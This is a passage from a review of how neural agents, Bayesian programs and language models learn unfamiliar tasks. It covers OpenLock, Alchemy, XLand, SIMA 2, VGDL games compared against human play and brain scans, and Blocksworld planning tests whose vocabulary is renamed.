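The network also performed well on maps larger than any in its training. Its performance relative to perfect play dropped only slightly when neighborhoods had seven or nine intersections instead of five. Two rounds of attention were almost enough for five intersections, but the advantage of networks with four rounds grew as the maps got larger, as one would expect if each round carried information farther from the goal.

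To look for such a process directly, the researchers froze the trained network and taught a separate decoder to read distances from its internal activity. After one round, the decoder could read a place's distance from the goal only if the place was close to it. With each further round, up to six, it could read longer distances, even though the network had trained with just four. On a map with 12 intersections, the area of accurate readings spread outward from the goal. Removing rounds also made the agent navigate worse, which strengthens the case that the network plans with a map of values. The decoder results alone would not establish this, because a decoder can pick up information that a network never uses.

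Planning over links is a narrower skill than finding abstract structure. The rules of movement were the same in every neighborhood. On Kumar and colleagues' tile boards, this type of network did better on the control boards than on boards made by a rule.

### Levers with a shared hidden structure

The OpenLock task tests whether an agent can carry a causal structure from one room to another. Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, describe a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. Only the gray levers ever matter, though nobody tells the player this. The rooms come in two kinds:

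- In a "common cause" room, one lever unlocks several others, and any of those unlocks the door.
- In a "common effect" room, any of several levers unlocks one particular lever, which unlocks the door.

Each attempt allows three actions, and then the room resets. The player has to find every solution, since a single solution looks the same in both kinds of room. An ideal player needs one more attempt than there are solutions. After practice in rooms with three working levers, the player moves to rooms with four, which may or may not have the same structure.

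Edmonds and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning methods. When the agents had 30 attempts per room and one visit to each, as people had, they learned nothing useful. So the researchers gave them 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. The best agents then learned to solve four-lever rooms from scratch in about 10 attempts for common cause and 25 for common effect. But practice on three-lever rooms almost always hindered them later, and only one method benefited from it, in common-cause rooms.

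Edmonds and colleagues wrote a Bayesian program that did transfer what it learned, under the same limits as people and with similar results. It tracked which colors and positions tended to matter and, separately, which causal structure was likely. Its designers had built in the assumption that the structure would be made from a chain, a common cause or a common effect. The program therefore shows how useful the right expectations are, but not where a learner could get them.

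The agents' failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained in only six rooms. Nikulin and colleagues estimate that meta-learning needs thousands of tasks. An agent that sees the same six rooms 200 times can do well by memorizing which levers work in each, but that knowledge makes it perform worse in the seventh room.

Language models start this task with much broader experience. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four of them a text version with three solutions per room. Some copies of each model also received a written list of the solutions to an earlier room with the same structure. The table gives the average number of attempts by the models and by people in the original experiments.

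| Player | Without earlier experience | With earlier experience | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | No |

Three of the four models beat people at solving an unfamiliar room, but experience helped people more, and sooner. Experienced people found their first solution in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, while experience did not make any model significantly faster at finding its first. Experience helped Gemini mainly with its second solution, which took 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models could use an abstract structure only after finding one solution in the new room, and that this is a difference in kind from people.

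The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The people had played through a series of earlier rooms, while the models had only read the answers to one. The people could also have learned that gray levers work and white ones don't, which would help them find a first solution sooner even if they didn't understand common causes. Knowing the structure isn't enough to work out which lever plays which part in a new room.

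### Potions whose effects keep changing

DeepMind's game *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) offers far more variety than six rooms. The player gets three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone's size, color or shape, and therefore its value, which ranges from −3 to 15 points. The player earns the value of each stone dropped into the cauldron. An episode consists of ten one-minute trials. Each trial has new stones and potions, but the same "chemistry" determines what the potions do throughout the episode. The next episode has a different chemistry, drawn from 167,424 possibilities.

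Some principles hold in every chemistry. Potions of the same color always have the same effect within an episode, and the colors come in opposite pairs. If red potions make small stones large, green potions make large stones small, so a player who knows about the pairs can learn about two colors from one dip. An agent that has learned these principles should experiment a little in the first trial and then waste few potions in the other nine.

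| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal Bayesian learner | 284.4 |
| V-MPO agent, with a transformer memory | 156.2 |
| Same design, playing a symbolic version without 3D images or movement | 155.4 |
| Program that tries random potions until a stone reaches its highest value | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent, with a recurrent memory | 140.2 |

The better agent closed only about 8% of the gap between the random strategy and the ideal learner. Replacing the complicated images with symbols did not help, so the images were not the cause. The agent dipped stones more or less at random, and the ideal learner could have worked out most of the chemistry from the same moves. But the agent used as many potions in the last trial as in the first, and its choices fitted a model of a player that did not know about opposite pairs.

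Wang and colleagues located the failure by giving agents extra information and seeing what improved their scores. In the symbolic game, telling agents the true chemistry raised scores nearly to the ideal, and telling them only which chemistries were still possible, given what they had seen, also raised scores substantially. So the agents could act well on a known chemistry but did not infer it on their own. In the 3D game, the same help worked fully only when agents also received the symbolic description of the stones and potions, which suggests that they had trouble connecting facts about the chemistry to what they saw.

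Another change worked without giving agents any secret information during the test. During training, they also had to report how many stones of each appearance and how many potions of each color were present. In the symbolic game, this brought their scores close to the ideal. The network could therefore learn the chemistry, but it had not done so in a billion episodes of training on rewards alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly found that a network could represent the solution to a task of finding paths through a star-shaped graph, but ordinary training did not find that solution.

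### Billions of generated tasks

DeepMind next trained agents on a much wider range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates both the terrain and the games. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added hidden rules for fusing objects, like those of the tile room. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible in this version.

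Their Adaptive Agent plays each task for several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial but the agent's memory does not, so a discovery in one trial can pay off in the next. Its training had four main parts:

- A transformer gave it access to its own earlier observations.
- The learning algorithm also trained it to predict rewards, values and its own actions up to four steps ahead.
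- An automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most left to gain, since most random tasks were too easy or too hard.
- In the early stages, the agent also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had already trained, a method called distillation.

The version that played alone drew on 25 billion tasks and trained for 100 billion steps. At the agent's rate of 7.5 observations per second, those steps equal more than 400 years of play.

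The agent's weights stayed fixed after training. With more trials, it scored higher on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one hand-designed task, some pairs of objects combine usefully, while another pair disappears and leaves the player stuck. The agent tried different combinations at first, then repeated the successful one with fewer wasted movements. It could also learn by watching a demonstration through its own camera, although it had never trained on demonstrations.

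The team compared the agent with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved from trial to trial, and the agent improved at least as fast as the people did. The comparison shows how quickly players improve, not how good they are, because the people complained of lag and the team measured all scores against the scores of a version of the agent with extra training on the same tasks. It also leaves out the agent's centuries of practice, so it supports only a claim about adaptation within a familiar kind of world.

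People could solve a task that required using one object to push another, but the agent could not. The team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The agent solved some tasks that people failed, probably because these demanded very precise control. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, adds that neither people nor the agent could solve some tasks, and that the agent's design requires observations of the same size in every task. An agent trained in XLand therefore could not simply start playing a game with a different kind of input.

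### From generated games to generated worlds

DeepMind's SIMA 2 starts from a Gemini language model, whereas the Adaptive Agent learned everything it knew in XLand. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained the model on recordings of people playing 3D video games and then by reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 looks at the screen, follows written instructions and operates a keyboard and mouse. Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself, since two Gemini models without the game training succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in games that SIMA 2 had practiced.

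The team then tested SIMA 2 in two games left out of this training. In Minecraft, the agent completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. It also outperformed its predecessor in ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village. On samples of these tasks, people who had never played succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA, and the team describes the agent as approaching that level. But the researchers counted only each person's first attempts, because people learned the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out the rapid learning that makes people good in new environments. The team also warns against reading much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agent explored badly.

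SIMA 2 can improve in a new game through further training. One Gemini model suggests tasks, another watches the attempts and scores them from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 learns from the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, it passed less than a quarter at first and eventually passed them all. Its average score rose above that of people with several hours of experience in the game. These scores came from a Gemini model, although the team had adjusted its scoring to agree with human preferences. This kind of learning changes the weights over many rounds of practice, so it is slower than the Adaptive Agent's, which took place in memory within minutes.

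The same procedure works in worlds that don't run on a game program. Genie 3, another DeepMind model, generates realistic scenes one image at a time in response to the player's controls. SIMA 2 practiced in cities generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and then did better on most tasks in generated natural landscapes. These were mainly navigation tasks, so they tested the agent's ability to find things in unfamiliar surroundings more than its ability to work out new rules.

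*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a more realistic successor in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists training agents like SIMA as a future use. According to the page, the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects can change or drift over time. A robot could not practice remembering the hampers for an hour in such a world. If objects sometimes change for no reason, an agent also has a hard time telling a hidden rule from a mistake by the generator.

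Other recent agents come closer to the problem Ritter and colleagues posed, in which both the environment and the goals are new. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MetaBFM, an agent trained on 10,000 variants of a simulated walking body and rewarded only for walking. In variants it had not seen, it could also pursue other rewards without more training. In a set of 50 robot-arm environments, it adapted to a new kind of goal, reaching a hidden target. The robot-arm test measured adaptation to new goals more than learning of new skills, because the targets were chosen from states already visited during exploration and reaching them required only familiar behavior.

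Researchers have also applied meta-learning to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a model to improve over several consecutive episodes of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on different games, such as Mastermind and mazes. Switching from Minesweeper to Mastermind is a larger change than moving from one Paris neighborhood to another.

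### How much comes from breadth, and how much from architecture?

The street-map experiments give the clearest evidence that architecture matters. The Episodic Planning Network and the networks it was compared with trained on the same neighborhoods, and the planning module roughly doubled the number of goals reached. The Adaptive Agents Team also compared networks of equal size on the same tasks. An ordinary recurrent network barely adapted, but it recovered most of the transformer's advantage when it could look back at individual past moments. Access to separate memories therefore seems to matter more than using a transformer.

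To test the effect of task variety, the team trained the same network on two pools of tasks. One combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks, and the other combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, for 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially the hardest ones. The larger pool has 125 times as many tasks but only ten times as many games, which set the rules and goals, so the task count exaggerates the difference in variety.

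The benefits of a broad task pool and a large network also depend on each other. The larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool, perhaps because a large network can more easily memorize a small pool. Performance rose steadily as the team enlarged the transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and as it extended the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps. Both changes helped most when the agent had several trials to adapt. But a larger network helped less when the tasks were too simple.

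Some of the gains came from a third factor, how training guides the network. Choosing training tasks at random from the same pool worked much worse than using the curriculum. Without a smaller agent to imitate at first, the 265-million-parameter network did worse than one with 23 million. In *Alchemy*, the counting exercise achieved what a transformer and a billion varied episodes had not. Nobody has varied all three factors in one experiment. The team's comparisons also used one training run per condition, and their settings differed from one comparison to the next, so they can't be used to calculate what percentage of the gains came from each factor.

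SIMA 2 is even harder to analyze, because it differs from its predecessor in its starting model, its data and its training method. Agents that start from a language model still need varied practice. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised language models' scores in environments outside their training by only 3.3 to 3.4 points on average. Some narrow training lowered scores. After a model with 7 billion parameters practiced in BabyAI, a simple grid world, its score on WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

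## People and machines learning the same unfamiliar video games

SIMA 2 and the people in its tests played the same games, but the comparison counted only each person's first attempts. To compare how people and machines learn, researchers need games that are new to both and a record of every move from the start. Several groups have made this comparison using one family of small video games. They first tested a program that had hand-written knowledge of game rules, and later tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they act.

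### A language for small games

Tom Schaul introduced the Video Game Description Language (VGDL) in 2013. Its games take place on a grid, and a few dozen lines of text can define one. The text has three main parts:

- The objects: which kinds exist and how each kind moves. Some stay put, some wander at random, and some chase or flee others.
- The interactions: what happens when objects of two kinds touch. One might block, push, destroy or pick up the other.
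- The endings: when the player wins or loses, usually when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero.

A separate map places the objects, so one game can have many levels with the same rules.

In *Bait*, for example, the player has to pick up a key and then reach a door. Falling into a hole is fatal, but pushing a box into the hole removes both. Someone who knows these rules still has to plan which holes to fill and in what order.

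In the experiments, players see only colored squares. Nobody tells them what the squares do or how to win. As in Dubey and colleagues' plain-block game, the squares don't look like keys or other familiar objects.

### The Explore-Model-Plan Agent

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, describe a program designed to learn these games from about as little play as people need. Their Explore-Model-Plan Agent treats each possible VGDL description as a hypothesis about the game. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions. The agent works as follows:

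1. It starts with a uniform prior, which means that it treats all descriptions as equally likely.
2. It stands still for 15 steps and watches how the other objects move.
3. It sets itself goals that will reveal rules, mainly to bring together any two kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch.
4. It uses the most likely description as a simulator and tries out sequences of moves there until it finds one that reaches a goal.
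5. It makes those moves in the real game and updates its beliefs about the rules.
6. If it ends up somewhere it did not predict, or a dangerous object nearby does, it plans again.

Once the agent has an idea of how to win, it pursues that goal too.

The update in step 5 uses Bayes' rule, as in the example of loose and stiff doors. When objects touch, the agent gives the observed events a probability of 1 − ε under rules that predict them exactly, and ε under any others. Because ε is small but not zero, one failed prediction can't completely rule out a hypothesis.

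Suppose that ε is 0.01 and the player wants to know what a green square does. The player walks into it empty-handed and cannot pass. Later the player picks up an orange square, tries again, and the green square disappears. If only three rules are possible, their probabilities change like this:

| Rule | At the start | After green blocks the empty-handed player | After green disappears for the player holding orange |
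|---|---|---|---|
| Green always blocks the player | 33.3% | 49.7% | 1% |
| Green always disappears | 33.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Green blocks the player unless the player holds orange | 33.3% | 49.7% | 98% |

The 98% comes from (0.99 × 0.99) ÷ (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99). Even after walking into the green square empty-handed a hundred times, the agent could not tell whether the square "always blocks" or "blocks unless the player holds orange". The agent therefore makes touching each kind of object a goal again whenever it gains or loses an item.

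In practice, the program keeps only the most likely set of interaction rules. When an event contradicts one of these rules, the program adds the simplest condition that would explain the event.

Planning is also difficult because many games give no reward until the player has completed a long sequence of steps. The agent therefore rewards itself for partial progress in the sequences it imagines. If it has to collect all the diamonds, it values each diamond collected and, to a lesser degree, each move toward the next one. It also ignores imagined situations that contain nothing new.

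### Results against people and deep learning

Tsividis and colleagues tested the agent on 90 games, which they also gave to 300 people, with 20 people playing each game. They measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A player who completes four of five levels in 800 steps scores 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004.

The agent was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games. On 79 of the 90, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs. This is a wide range, but other agents were much further from human efficiency. Double DQN, a model-free deep RL agent that trains a many-layered neural network from rewards, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

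In *Zelda*, the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding moving creatures. People and the Explore-Model-Plan Agent could finish the game within 500 steps. Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million.

These figures measure the number of moves and do not include computation. The agent had up to 24 hours per game, while people played in real time. The result for deep RL is also unsurprising, because people usually finished within 1,000 moves, when a deep RL agent is still moving mostly at random.

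The agent needed more than a language for describing rules to be efficient. When the researchers replaced its exploration goals with random moves, it failed badly in games where a player must do several things in order before finding out how to win. Without credit for imagined progress, it could not solve even one level of some games.

Still, the researchers supplied that language by hand. Both the games and the agent's hypotheses were written in VGDL, so the agent only had to search for rules of the right form. The researchers also told it which object it controlled and which objects were walls, and gave it a list of objects and events instead of an image. In Chollet's terms, its developers had done much of the generalizing.

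Tsividis and colleagues defend this choice as a way to model an adult, who also starts with knowledge of objects, causes and goals. They leave open where people get that knowledge and whether the approach would work in environments that fit the agent's hypotheses less well. For instance, the agent's hypotheses only allow objects to affect each other by touching. In a game where a switch opens a distant door, it could not learn that rule, however long it played.

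### Reasoning models play the same games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) reported how language models perform without a built-in rule vocabulary. It compared the models with 32 adults who had learned VGDL games in a brain scanner. The recordings came from *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023).

Each person played six games with nine levels each. Players had 60 seconds on each level, which restarted after every win or loss, and then moved on to the next level whether or not they had won. Later levels added new objects and rules. Two groups of participants played slightly different sets of six games, and the researchers tested the reasoning models on both sets, for a total of 108 levels.

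The researchers tested eight reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Five were Qwen3.5 models with between 9 billion and 397 billion parameters, and the others were DeepSeek V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. They compared these with the Explore-Model-Plan Agent, Double DQN and the model-based deep RL agent EfficientZero V2.

The reasoning models did not train on the games. At each step, a model received a text description of every object's color and position and of what the player was carrying. It then wrote out its reasoning and chose an action. Its earlier observations, actions and reasoning stayed in its input, so it could learn in context. It had to win a level twice in a row before moving to the next one.

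In one recorded example, DeepSeek V3.2 began *Zelda* by writing more than 12,000 characters, mostly about which object it controlled. It chose "up", saw that the dark blue object had moved up, and concluded that it controlled that object. It then calculated the distances to the other two objects and went to the nearer one. After its first win, it inferred that it had to carry the orange object to the green one. Later it died by touching a gold object, and it wrote in its reasoning that gold had sounded like treasure.

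### How closely did they match human learning?

Botos and colleagues counted how many steps each player needed to win a level for the first time. They compared people with machines using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of results would have to shift to match the other. One can calculate it by sorting both sets from fastest to slowest and averaging the gaps between matching results. They used the logarithms of the step counts, so that going from 50 steps to 100 counts as much as going from 500 to 1,000. If three people needed 50, 100 and 200 steps and a machine needed 100, 200 and 400 in three runs, every gap would be a factor of two, and the distance would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

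| Player | Distance from people in steps to first win | Median steps for a later win on the same level |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) to 0.65 (V4-Flash) | 45 to 88 |
| Explore-Model-Plan Agent | 0.49 | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 40 |

If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.28 means a typical gap of a factor of 1.3, and 3.07 means a factor of about 22. If they are base 10, the factors are about 1.9 and 1,200. The ranking is the same in either base, and seven of the eight reasoning models were closer to people than the Explore-Model-Plan Agent.

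The deep RL agents lost even though Botos and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings for each one on every game. The researchers also fixed seven errors in an earlier version of Double DQN, including one that had restricted its random exploration to two of its six actions. EfficientZero's distance includes its practice on simplified levels designed to help it get started.

However, the distance covers only levels that a player won, so a model that wins only easy levels can look very similar to people. Qwen3.5-9B solved 12 of the 108 levels. On those, its median number of steps, averaged across games, was 61, compared with 73 for people. V4-Flash was the reasoning model furthest from people on this measure, but it solved more levels than any other model except V3.2.

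People solved 75% of their levels. The reasoning models solved between 11% and 65%, with DeepSeek V3.2 solving the most. The Explore-Model-Plan Agent solved 64%, and Double DQN solved 28%. The best reasoning models came close to human performance on *Bait* and *Zelda* but did far worse on *Lemmings*, in which the player digs tunnels to guide walking creatures past hazards.

The rules for moving between levels make these percentages hard to compare. People could try all nine levels of a game even if they failed the third, but a model that got stuck on the third level could not try the other six, and those counted as unsolved. The paper's appendix gives higher rates, including 87% for DeepSeek V3.2, apparently because those rates include only the levels that a model reached.

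Written reasoning greatly helped the stronger models. Without it, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of levels instead of 65%, and the largest Qwen model solved 19% instead of 55%. The smallest Qwen model, which solved only 11% with reasoning, did no worse without it.

People and models differed most clearly after their first win. People won a level faster the next time, as someone who has understood it should. Some reasoning models instead repeated their first winning route exactly, including the detours. For example, a model might go to the door, fetch the key and return to the door, although its reasoning had already mentioned going straight to the key. Smaller models also repeated their old moves when creatures were in different places.

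This habit became weaker as the Qwen models got larger and was essentially absent in the DeepSeek models, so it is not a general limitation of reasoning models. It also can't be the only reason reasoning models were slower than people in their repeat wins, since every reasoning model, including the DeepSeek models, had a higher median than people.

### What the brain scans add

Two players can take the same number of steps while representing the game differently, so Botos and colleagues tested whether each model's internal activity could predict activity in people's brains. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans from 21 of the 32 participants. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

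The researchers gave each reasoning model a text version of what a person had seen up to a given moment. They recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the text but before it wrote anything. Then they fitted a weighted sum of that activity to the scanner's signal at each point in the brain, allowing for the delay in blood flow. They fitted the weights on two-thirds of the levels and tested the predictions on the rest. They also separated out the effects of button presses, the passage of time, and which game and level the person was playing.

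In the brain's visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the strongest reasoning models and below 0.015 for the best of the other agents. The gap was roughly tenfold in all six groups of brain regions the researchers examined, which also included frontal and motor areas.

Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal. Such low values are common in this kind of research because fMRI data are noisy. Researchers often estimate the best achievable score by showing people the same thing twice, but that wasn't possible here because every person played differently.

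Two controls make an accidental match unlikely. The trained models predicted brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as networks with the same design but random weights, so the result depended on what the models had learned in training. Shuffling the order of a model's activity within a game also made its predictions less accurate, so the match depended on what was happening from moment to moment.

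Other tests suggest that the match had little to do with learning rules or planning. Telling a model the game's true rules or removing half of the game's history from its input barely changed how well it predicted brain activity. Removing 90% of the history lowered accuracy only modestly. If the predictions had depended on what the model had learned about the game, these changes should have affected them more. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match is between representations of the current game state, not between ways of learning or planning. In addition, the model that predicted brain activity best, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did not play best.

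The comparison puts the Explore-Model-Plan Agent at a disadvantage because the researchers used only its current beliefs about the rules, not its planning or exploration. Tomov and colleagues had found that these beliefs predicted brain activity better than Double DQN did, and Botos and colleagues reproduced that result in 19 of 23 brain regions. The reasoning models predicted brain activity better than both. Researchers can therefore use brain scans to rank the models they test, but the top-ranked model may still work very differently from a brain.

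### Unequal conditions

The models and the people received the games in different forms, which could have affected the results. The models received exact coordinates, so they did not have to find objects in an image. People had to find the objects on a screen, but they could take in the layout at a glance, which is harder to do from a list of coordinates. It is not obvious who had the advantage.

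The models' main instructions also described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. Adults know much of this already, and DeepSeek V3.2 won its first level of *Zelda* without the hints. But the main results come from models that had this help, so they don't show how well models would do with only the list of objects.

The models had more time to think than people did. People had 60 seconds per level in games that kept moving, while a model could write thousands of characters before each step. People would probably have solved more than 75% of the levels if the games had paused while they thought. A robot in a house where things keep happening would face time pressure closer to what the human players faced.

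The models may also have read about similar games in training. The researchers replaced the objects' names with colors, which makes a game harder to recognize. But *Bait* resembles the well-known puzzle *Sokoban*, so both models and people could apply what they know about pushing boxes.

Each model also played each set of levels only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The study tested only eight open models, with a simple text interface and no tools. It included none of the leading closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it cannot show how close the strongest AI systems of 2026 came to people.

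### Learning from advice as well as experience

People rarely learn a game entirely alone, because someone often tells them what to avoid. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, extended the Explore-Model-Plan approach to include advice. Their program combines the evidence from its own play, E, with a written message, L, to judge a possible set of rules, T:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

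P(T) favors simple games, whereas the earlier agent's prior was uniform. For example, any two kinds of object have only a 25% chance of affecting each other. The program estimates P(E | T) by running the proposed rules as a game and checking how often the observed events occur. It uses a language model to estimate P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that message.

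Suppose the program gives a 10% chance to the rule that yellow squares are deadly. It then reads a warning to avoid yellow, which someone who believed the rule would be 20 times as likely to write as someone who didn't. The probability rises to (0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69% before the program has touched a yellow square.

The researchers tested 120 people and the program on ten VGDL games. Some players learned only from experience, while others also read advice from an earlier player. Advice written by people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions. Advice written by the program helped people about as much as advice from other people did.

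Bad advice could slow learning. About 11% of the human messages contained errors. After a false warning that green squares were dangerous, both a person and the program avoided them completely for their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times. The program also made little use of human messages that relied on comparisons, such as "orange is like terminator", or described a general strategy instead of a rule.

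Colas and colleagues also tested a language model by itself, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with prompts that encouraged it to reason and keep notes. It solved no levels in seven of the ten games and no more than one in each of the other three. The reasoning models that Botos and colleagues tested a year later did much better on similar games. These models were newer, were trained to reason, and had the whole history of play in their input, so we can't tell from the two studies which change mattered most.

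### Writing the rules as code

Language models can also help with the problem of the hand-made vocabulary, because an agent can have one write the rules of its environment as an ordinary computer program instead of choosing among VGDL rules. In an early example, WorldCoder, a language model writes a simulator in Python and a planner then runs it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts WorldCoder with systems in which the language model itself predicts what will happen next. *Code World Model* (2026) points out that people can inspect, test and revise a simulator written as code. Researchers have since used executable game models on the puzzles of *ARC-AGI-3*.

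Writing correct rules is a separate skill from finding the evidence for them. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) tests the first skill by giving language models recordings of play and asking for the VGDL file that would produce them. The models get varying amounts of help, from a grammar and one example to a file with only some of the rules missing. Because the recordings already exist, the models do not have to choose actions in the game.

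Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, tested a complete agent called TheoryCoder. It starts with up to ten random moves. The language model GPT-4o then writes a Python program that predicts the effect of each action, and the agent uses this program to plan its next actions. When the actual result differs from the prediction, GPT-4o receives both and revises the program.

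Python can express rules that VGDL cannot. In *Baba Is You*, players change the rules by pushing words, and forming the sentence "rock is flag" turns every rock into a flag. In one level, the player has to push rocks into a substance called goop, which makes both disappear. GPT-4o removed the rock but left the goop in its first revision, and needed four revisions to get the rule right.

TheoryCoder solved every level of *Sokoban* and *Push Boulders 1*, two VGDL games on which the Explore-Model-Plan Agent had done poorly. GPT-4o's first program was good enough in both games. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that had to propose the moves itself, solved one of five levels in *Sokoban* and one of four in *Push Boulders 1*. In *Baba Is You*, o1 failed five of 13 levels. It still failed four when the researchers gave it the true rules and an outline of a winning plan, so its main difficulty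 there was probably working out the individual moves.

TheoryCoder had less to discover than the VGDL players because it received a description of each game in plain English. Ahmed and colleagues also wrote its high-level actions by hand, arguing that people already have such concepts when they start a game. For *Sokoban*, they defined an action for pushing one box into a hole. They had to specify that no other box may end up stuck, because otherwise the agent could get one box into a hole but push another into a corner, which loses the game.

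## Planning tests of language models when the wording changes

When Botos and colleagues gave video games to reasoning models, they replaced the objects' names with colors so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training about keys and doors. Planning researchers have built whole tests on this idea, in which they keep a problem's structure, change its names or story, and compare the scores. A model that plans from the stated rules should score about the same after the change, while one that relies on familiar words should score lower. Conventional planning programs treat every name as an arbitrary symbol, so they can still solve a renamed problem, as *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) points out.

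### One problem in two vocabularies

Many of these tests use Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand moves one block at a time between stacks on a table. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four blocks. In the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, the blocks become objects a to d, and unrelated English words replace the actions and facts.

| | Ordinary wording | Renamed |
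|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue, and yellow is on orange | a craves b, and d craves c |
| | Blue and orange are on the table | Planet b, planet c |
| | Nothing is on red or yellow | Province a, province d |
| | The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Goal | Orange is on red | c craves a |
| Step 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast d from c |
| Step 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb d |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
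| Step 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome c from a |

Both prompts list what each action requires and changes, so one can solve the renamed problem without realizing that it is about blocks. Only "overcome" makes one object crave another. Overcoming c from a requires "province a", which is already true, and "pain c", which comes from attacking c. Attacking c requires "province c", which feasting d from c provides. But feasting also removes "harmony", which attacking requires, so one has to restore it by succumbing d before attacking c.

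### What GPT-4 could and could not do

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems. Each prompt contained the rules, one solved example and a new problem, and a program checked whether the model's plan worked. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems in ordinary wording, 4.3% with misleading words like those above, and 2% when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's success with ordinary wording was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning.

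GPT-4's other errors fit that conclusion. It still failed 23% of the time when the new problem was the solved example itself with the goals listed in a different order. Many of its failed plans were not even nearly right, because they still missed the goal when the researchers rechecked them under looser rules that ignored the conditions for each action and the facts that an action makes false.

The size of such a drop depends partly on the new names. *Lomekwi* (2026) compared three kinds of label in a game about discovering tools, using a Claude Opus model. Pronounceable nonsense words led the model to invent a fantasy game. Random strings avoided this, but the model had trouble handling them reliably. Single letters worked best. A low score with random strings may partly reflect trouble copying them. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026)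 found that a language model's success rate in Blocksworld fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as the researchers renamed more of the facts. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were badly written or impossible in the situation.

### Maps described in words

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues ran another early test in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), adapting experiments on human cognitive maps for eight language models. They used six graphs and changed the story around them by describing the points as rooms, people or objects.

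In one prompt, the lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which contains $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which contains $50. The model should choose room 2. One detail then changes, as when Tolman put food in a familiar maze. If room 5 now holds $100, the model should switch to room 1. It should also switch if the doors change so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5.

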